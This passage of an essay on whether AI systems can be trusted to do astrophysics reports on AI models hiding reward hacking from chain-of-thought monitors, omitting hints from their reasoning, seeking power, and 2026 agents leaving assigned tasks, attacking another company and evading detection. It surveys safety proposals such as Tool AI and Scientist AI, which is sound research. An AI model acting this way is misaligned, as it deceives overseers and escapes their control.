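The theorem rules out only certainty, so such training might still produce an honest system most of the time. It also doesn't cover methods that use a system's inner workings. A better instrument can also make a latent variable observable, as Galle's telescope did for Neptune. But astronomers often have the same data as the machine and lack only the ability to interpret it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its laser measurements straight to its operator, who cannot understand them.

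An honest answer wouldn't settle an astronomical question either. Friedl and colleagues define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs, and those beliefs can be wrong. If the model's beliefs about the neutron stars had been wrong, a direct translator would have reported them anyway.

### The reasoning a system writes down

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AI systems can read these steps for signs that the model is choosing an answer because an astronomer expects it. A reader doesn't need to understand the physics to be alarmed by a line such as "the reviewers favour dark matter, so I will say that".

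In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. An AI monitor that read the model's chain of thought caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60 per cent. The team then penalised the model for writing about cheating. The model largely stopped mentioning it but went on cheating. Developers therefore lose much of the benefit of monitoring a model's chain of thought if they train the model to make it look innocent.

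A model may also leave things out without any such training. The same year, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

These models are old by now, but newer ones may not be easier to monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become harder to monitor. This is one company's finding about one model, but Astra also solved the most problems in *TheoPhysEval*, so a model's reasoning may become harder to monitor just as its physics becomes harder to check.

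A complete and honest chain of thought could show that a system wasn't trying to deceive anyone. But if the argument were beyond human understanding, people couldn't tell a mistaken step from a correct one.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the numbers that a model computes as it reads a sentence. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the sentence is true. Training a probe usually requires sentences that researchers already know to be true or false.

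In 2022 Collin Burns, with a different group, proposed a method that doesn't need them, called contrast-consistent search. The probe considers a claim and its denial, and gives them probabilities p and q of being true. Training looks for weights that minimise

(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01. If the probe gives both statements 0.5, the penalty is 0.25, and if it gives both 0.9, the penalty is 1.45.

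But an astronomer who believes a claim will usually disbelieve its denial, so a probe that detected what an astronomer would believe would get the same low penalty as one that detected the truth.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness in several methods. Some used no labels, and others learned from easy questions with known answers. In one test, a model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem after reading that a character agreed with one of them. The character was no more likely to agree with the right solution, but including this opinion still made the methods less accurate. In another test, which used statements from a political fact-checking website, most methods detected a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

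The team also tried training sets with nearly all examples of one kind, and questions with no factual answer. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only in part. The models had 8 and 70 billion parameters and answered without writing out their reasoning, so larger ones might do better. But the challenges are realistic for astronomy, where false alarms can far outnumber discoveries and some questions can't be answered from the available data.

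Other results are more encouraging. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are consistent with one another and that the model can easily predict from each other. On a task at which the model was much better than people, the method reached 80 per cent accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while human labellers reached 60 per cent. The method failed when the researchers pretended to prefer any poem containing the word "sun", because nothing the model had learned about good poems would lead it to that rule.

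Astronomers would need to know whether a model represents what is true more prominently than what astronomers would accept. It may do so if it predicts telescope data, because that requires representing what is really there. For a model trained mostly on human writing, representing what people believe is at least as useful as representing what is true.

One of the most successful methods that the Claude agents found in 2026 combined contrast-consistent search with the weak supervisor's labels. It recovered 93 per cent of the gap on chat preferences, so a model's internal states can be very useful even when the labels are poor. But that task was to predict people's preferences, where the right answer is whatever people would approve of.

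Burns and colleagues had already found that training student models on a weak supervisor's flawed labels can make correct answers easier to find inside the models. A probe of the models' internal states was 72 per cent accurate before this training and 78 per cent accurate after it, compared with 82 per cent for models fully trained on correct answers. However, the researchers needed correct answers to train the probe.

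### What a good record shows

People might reasonably trust a system that had answered every checkable question correctly. How far its record supports its other answers depends on what else could explain the record. To compare an honest system with one that simulates astronomers, multiply the initial odds by

probability of the record if the system is honest / probability of the record if it simulates astronomers

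If an honest system and a dishonest one would answer all the checkable questions in the same way, both would be equally likely to produce the same record of successes. That record would not make honesty any more likely, whether it contained 300 successes or 30,000. It would still make incompetence very unlikely.

Questions that astronomers would have got wrong at the time but have since settled are more informative. The blog post *Training AI to do alignment research* suggests withholding everything from after 2020 and checking whether AI agents can discover the main results of later research. A cosmologist could train a model on material from before 1998 and ask it whether the expansion of the universe is slowing down, as most experts then expected. Suppose that an honest system would get half of such questions right and a simulator only a tenth. Each correct answer would multiply the odds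 that the system is honest by five, and three would multiply them by 125.

The post also recommends training on questions where graders have no strong opinions, so that a system gains less by agreeing with them. It acknowledges that the plan fails if a system already has another aim, such as getting the highest possible score. A commenter objects that the plan works only if the system cannot tell original research from work that people can grade, and that ensuring this might mean withholding so much knowledge that the system would be useless for research. The 1998 test has a similar problem. Far less text and data existed then, and a model might fail simply because it was trained on so little.

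The record should also come from questions as hard as the ones that matter. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles. Compared with models without this training, they did better on moderately harder puzzles but no better, or slightly worse, on the hardest. Ansh argues that developers don't have to rely on training with easy questions to prepare a system for hard ones. Some fields, such as cryptography, may be as hard as those people can't check, and easier to check only because more people have worked on them. A system could build its record there and then move to another field. For an AI physicist, mathematics with machine-checked proofs could be such a field, though success there would be little evidence of how well it judges noisy telescope data.

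Ansh adds that a system with aims of its own could probably tell which fields people could check, and behave well only where they did. The ratio above would then be 1 again, no matter how hard the questions were.

A record of correct answers on checkable questions is good evidence of ability on similar questions of similar difficulty. It is evidence of honesty only if it includes cases in which the experts were wrong and the system had no way of knowing that anyone would find out. Suppose a system had such a record on gamma-ray sources and claimed that a particular dwarf galaxy should give off a dark matter signal. Astronomers would have good reason to point a telescope at that galaxy, even if none of them could follow the argument. They would have much less reason to accept the system's account of what lies beyond the observable universe, because its record would contain no similar cases.

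## Must a system able to do this work be a general agent?

Wrong answers in astrophysics rarely do much harm because, as Hogg points out, almost nobody uses the results for anything outside the field. If an AI's mistaken prediction sends astronomers to the wrong dwarf galaxy, they lose a few nights of telescope time. But a system capable of working out what dark matter is might also be capable of breaking into computers or manipulating the people who use it. Checking its physics would not reveal this danger, because the physics could still be correct.

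Several researchers have proposed ways to get the science without building such a system. One is Aguirre, a cosmologist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues against AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose all at once. He is less worried about systems that lack at least one of these properties. The chapter "Engineering the future" gives the example of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person but can do nothing else. The researchers' proposals differ mainly in which of the three properties the AI would lack.

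### A neural network that steadies a mirror

A narrow AI system has already worked on LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory. Even the strongest gravitational waves move LIGO's mirrors by only about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, while tides and ground vibrations are about ten trillion times larger. The mirrors hang from pendulums that filter out most of the faster shaking. A controller corrects the slower movements, below about 3 Hz, by gently twisting the mirrors.

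The controller also adds noise. Between 10 and 30 Hz, readings from the sensors that measure a mirror's tilt are mostly sensor noise, and the controller moves the mirror in response. In a LIGO news release (2025), Christopher Wipf of Caltech compares this to the faint hiss of noise-cancelling headphones in a quiet room. The added noise is at the frequencies where astronomers would detect mergers of unusually heavy black holes.

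Google DeepMind and physicists from LIGO and Italy's Gran Sasso Science Institute trained a small neural network to do the controller's job. Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, describe how:

1. They measured how the mirrors respond and built a simulation from the measurements.
2. The network practised in the simulation by trial and error. It earned a score between 0 and 1 for keeping the mirrors aligned, another for acting very little between 8 and 30 Hz, and another for acting very little above 40 Hz.
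3. They multiplied the three scores to get the reward. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.73, but 1, 1 and 0.1 give only 0.1, so the network could not make up for one bad failure by doing well elsewhere.
4. They varied the ground vibrations and the instability of the mirrors between practice runs, so that the network would cope with changing conditions.
5. They stopped the training, tested the finished network under difficult simulated conditions, and put it in place of the usual controller at LIGO's site in Livingston, Louisiana.

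The network cut the controller's noise between 10 and 30 Hz by a factor of more than 30, and by up to 100 in parts of that range. The best-documented run, on 5 December 2024, lasted a little over ten minutes, and the tests totalled well over an hour. The network ran only one of LIGO's many control loops, the hardest, so the observatory as a whole did not become 30 times more sensitive. Tracey and Buchli (2025), in *Using AI to perceive the universe in greater depth*, estimate that using the method on all the mirror loops could let astronomers observe hundreds more events a year.

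The network is technically an agent, but it receives one sensor signal and sends out one correction, so it could do little harm beyond disturbing a mirror. The physicists could also judge how well it worked by measuring the noise, without understanding how it did so.

Narrow systems are limited because somebody has to define the task. The LIGO team knew which noise it wanted to remove and could write a score for removing it, but nobody can write one for "find the right theory of dark matter". Supporters of narrow AI reply that people can do this part of the work themselves.

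### Tools for physicists

Aguirre makes this reply in his case for what he calls Tool AI. He argues that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because people already do that job and would do it better with powerful tools. For a system to count as a tool in his sense, people must make the important decisions, and if the system acts on its own, its developers must guarantee limits on what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a figure for the probability of failure and a reason to believe the figure, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields.

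Aguirre hopes that some guarantees will take the form of mathematical proofs, for instance a proof that people can always switch a system off. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but he calls doing this for an AI system very ambitious. He also suggests combining several components, some of which people might not understand, into a larger system whose workings they can monitor.

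Aguirre accepts that progress would be slower and that cures for some diseases would come later. He replies that nearly everyone will still benefit if people wait until somebody knows how to build more powerful AI safely, whereas a catastrophe might be irreversible. His reply is stronger for astrophysics than for medicine, because nobody dies from waiting longer to learn what dark matter is.

If only a superhuman system could solve a problem, physicists with tools would never solve it, and Aguirre could only tell them to wait. His proposal also depends on companies and governments agreeing not to build the systems he opposes. In a May 2026 interview, he called for legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026). He is not certain that people could manage even tools. He thinks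 they probably could if the tools stayed about as powerful as the best systems at the time he wrote, but the best systems have since become much more capable.

### Separate services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that very capable AI need not be a single agent. Developers usually build AI for particular tasks, and he expected them to continue until a large collection of services could together do almost anything. Each service would do a limited job and then stop.

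In astrophysics, one service might search the literature, another propose theories, another derive predictions from them, and another compare the predictions with observations. An astronomer would decide what to pass from one to the next. None of the services would need the goal of finding out what dark matter is.

Critics object that some problems can't be divided this way, and that services connected closely enough would behave like one agent. Drexler's supporters can reply that people control the connections and can inspect or cut them. This control would help if a service unexpectedly requested network access, for example, but it would help less if the service produced a theory that nobody could follow.

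A developer today would also be tempted to use copies of one general model for all four services. Each copy would have a narrow assignment but broad abilities, and only its permissions would stop it from doing other things.

### An AI that knows no people

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes another way to limit a system's abilities, which he calls STEM AI. Developers would train the system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools to inspect its internal workings and make sure its reasoning stayed within those subjects.

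A system that had never learned how people think would be much less able to deceive them. It also couldn't replace its own answers with the ones astronomers expected, because it would have no information about what they believed.

Hubinger considers the proposal's narrow range of uses one of its main weaknesses, but this hardly matters to someone who only wants astrophysics. He also warns that a system confined to science might create an unconfined model. Because the confined system couldn't reason about people, it couldn't help researchers make other AI systems safe, although its discoveries might make dangerous ones easier to build.

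The models that do best on physics problems were trained on enormous amounts of human writing full of arguments, flattery and lies. Nobody has shown that a model trained on science alone could do as well. The physics literature is a tiny part of their training data, and even physics papers contain plenty about people, such as authors defending their work against rivals. Developers would have to remove this material without losing the physics.

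One possible remedy is to have a powerful general system produce training examples for a smaller one that learns about a single field. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests this as a way to pass on some of the larger system's ability without its wider knowledge. But somebody would first have to build the larger system, so the remedy makes astrophysics safer only if that system is already safe.

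### Reading out what a model has learned

Hubinger also describes microscope AI, in which developers would train a model to predict a set of data, such as a survey of galaxies, and check that it was only modelling the data and not searching for ways to achieve something. They would then study its internal workings to find out what it had learned, and people would use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The model itself would never act or answer questions. Hubinger quotes the researcher Chris Olah, who compares looking into a neural network to looking through a telescope, since both can teach people about what lies on the other side.

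It may be impossible to separate modelling from searching. A model that can predict the best move for a chess player probably has to search for that move itself. This should be less of a problem when modelling galaxies, which don't have aims, but the problem would return if astronomers used such a model to find the best design for a telescope.

Reading out the knowledge is the bigger obstacle. Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters a few of AlphaZero's ideas, but only after discarding nearly all the candidates. Physicists still don't fully understand how a single galaxy can reveal the density of matter in its universe. If a model's theory used concepts that no human could grasp, people could not read it out. Microscope AI could therefore help with knowledge that people have merely failed to find, but not with the most extreme version of step 1, in which people cannot understand the theory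 itself.

Hubinger supports the proposal by arguing that better human understanding may be enough when people have only a few important decisions to make. Astronomers are often in that position, for instance when they choose which large telescope to build next.

### A predictor with no aims

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who helped develop modern neural networks, has a more ambitious plan. He and his colleagues want to build a Scientist AI, which would explain data and make predictions but have no goals of its own. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. The system was still under construction in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

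Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design, which would work as follows on the gamma-ray excess at the centre of the Milky Way:

1. Software sorts the training material into facts and claims. A telescope's measurement counts as a fact, but "dark matter causes the excess" becomes "an astronomer wrote that dark matter causes the excess".
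2. The model learns to explain why the astronomer wrote this. One explanation it must consider is that the claim is true.
3. When someone asks about the claim itself, the model estimates how likely it is to be true given all the data, not how likely an astronomer is to say so.
4. Training rewards the model for explaining a fixed set of data. It never rewards the model for what happens after people act on an answer.
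5. A separate program releases the answer, or withholds it if the model predicts too great a risk of harm.

Bengio and colleagues hope the model will therefore report what it has worked out rather than what people would believe, though they say the design only partly solves this problem. They specify what the sorting software must do but don't provide the software.

Their argument for safety concerns harms that no single mistake could cause. For such a harm, they prove that under certain assumptions

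probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible predictors with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate the risk of harm in many answers, in a coordinated way. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards this. Both claims are plausible, but how low the probability is depends on both numbers, and nobody has measured either for a real system.

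A related argument is that the design makes theories of the world less likely if they contain a hidden agenda, because each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its initial probability. Ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 (2¹⁰) times less likely, and an elaborate agenda would need many more than ten. But this penalty helps only if the model comes close to the calculation it is meant to approximate.

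The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, or agents that somebody builds around the predictor. Such an agent takes very little to build. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone always makes the move it rates highest. Similarly, a predictor that estimates the effects of actions becomes part of an agent if another program keeps carrying out the most promising action. Bengio and colleagues would put that other program in separate code that people can inspect. The predictor's estimates would at least not depend on how anyone planned to use them, so people could limit or remove the other program without retraining the predictor.

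Even a system that only answers questions can influence events. A forecast of an election might change the result, and a system that could choose between several self-fulfilling forecasts would have some power over the outcome. Astrophysics largely avoids this problem because galaxies don't react to predictions, though the system's answers could still affect which telescopes people build.

### Planning, experiments and resources

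Besides answering questions, scientists plan experiments, obtain equipment and change their plans when a result surprises them, which sounds like work for an agent. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would be better than tools that only answer questions, even at purely intellectual tasks, because agents could choose what data to collect and which calculations to run. Companies would then have a reason to turn their tools into agents, even for customers who only wanted answers.

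In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can choose experiments without wanting anything. It can calculate how much each one would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

Suppose that dark matter and neutron stars are equally likely to cause the gamma-ray excess. The uncertainty is then one bit, as for a coin toss. A radio survey has a 90 per cent chance of finding many neutron stars if they are the cause, and a 10 per cent chance if dark matter is. Either result would make one explanation 90 per cent likely and reduce the uncertainty by 0.53 bits, to 0.47. A poorer survey, with chances of 60 and 40 per cent, would reduce it by only 0.03 bits. The system would recommend the better survey, and people would decide whether to carry it out. If they did, they would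 add the results to the data and ask the system again.

This is slower than letting an agent run the whole project, but the delay matters less in astrophysics than in most fields. A survey can take years, so a few days of human deliberation before each one would add little. Delays would matter more for a supernova that astronomers have to observe within hours, but a narrow program with fixed rules can send the alerts. They would also matter for long calculations, where a person can't approve every step, but a system could do those as an agent on a computer that isn't connected to anything else.

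An agent's need for resources is more worrying. An agent determined to discover what dark matter is would benefit from more computers and telescope time, and it couldn't finish if someone switched it off. Bengio and colleagues argue that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable agent such reasons to seek power and protect itself. Astronomers must usually apply to a committee for time on a major telescope, which is already a partial safeguard. A machine's proposals could go through the same committee.

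These replies show that much of astrophysics could proceed without a general agent, but they don't show that the alternatives would work as well. Deep Loop Shaping is the only proposal here that people have tested on an astronomical instrument. The models that are best at physics calculations are general models that contain a great deal of information about people, and developers already run them as agents.

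### What to let a system do

Events in 2026 showed that such agents don't always stay within their assigned tasks. In July OpenAI described a long-running model that had acted against its instructions. In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had left their assigned test and attacked another company. In September Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in the recent incidents had tried to avoid detection and had worked together towards goals nobody had given them.

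None of these agents was doing astrophysics, but a physics agent built from the same kind of model might behave in the same way. If it earned a reward for finding LIGO's fake signals, for example, it might look for the records of when the secret team had moved the mirrors. A harmless subject is therefore no reason to give a system broad access. It should start with only what the task requires, which for most work in astrophysics is not much:

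| Task | Access it needs | Access it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Steadying a mirror | One sensor signal and one control signal | Everything else at the observatory |
| Sorting telescope alerts | A copy of the alerts | Control of the telescope |
| Deriving a formula | An isolated computer with mathematical software | The internet |
| Analysing observations | A copy of the data | The original data and the records of any fake signals |
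| Choosing what to observe | A way to submit proposals | The power to approve them |

Cutting off the internet would do little harm to a system's calculations, since web access made little difference in the tests by Chandra and colleagues. Literature searches are harder to do offline, but a system could search a stored copy of the published papers.

Permissions should also depend on whether the system can change after it has been tested. The LIGO network stopped learning before it controlled the mirrors, so the physicists knew they were using the same network they had tested. A general agent that keeps notes from one task to the next can behave differently in real work than it did in the test. Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that starts afresh with every question, which prevents this but would make a long project awkward. A compromise would be to let an agent keep notes during one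 project, store them where people could read them, and delete them at the end.

Isolation can fail, as it did for the agents that attacked another company, so operators would also need to monitor the system and be able to stop it. Even a perfectly isolated system still affects the outside world through the people who use its answers. If an astronomer copies its code onto an observatory's computer and runs it, the code can do whatever the astronomer's account allows.
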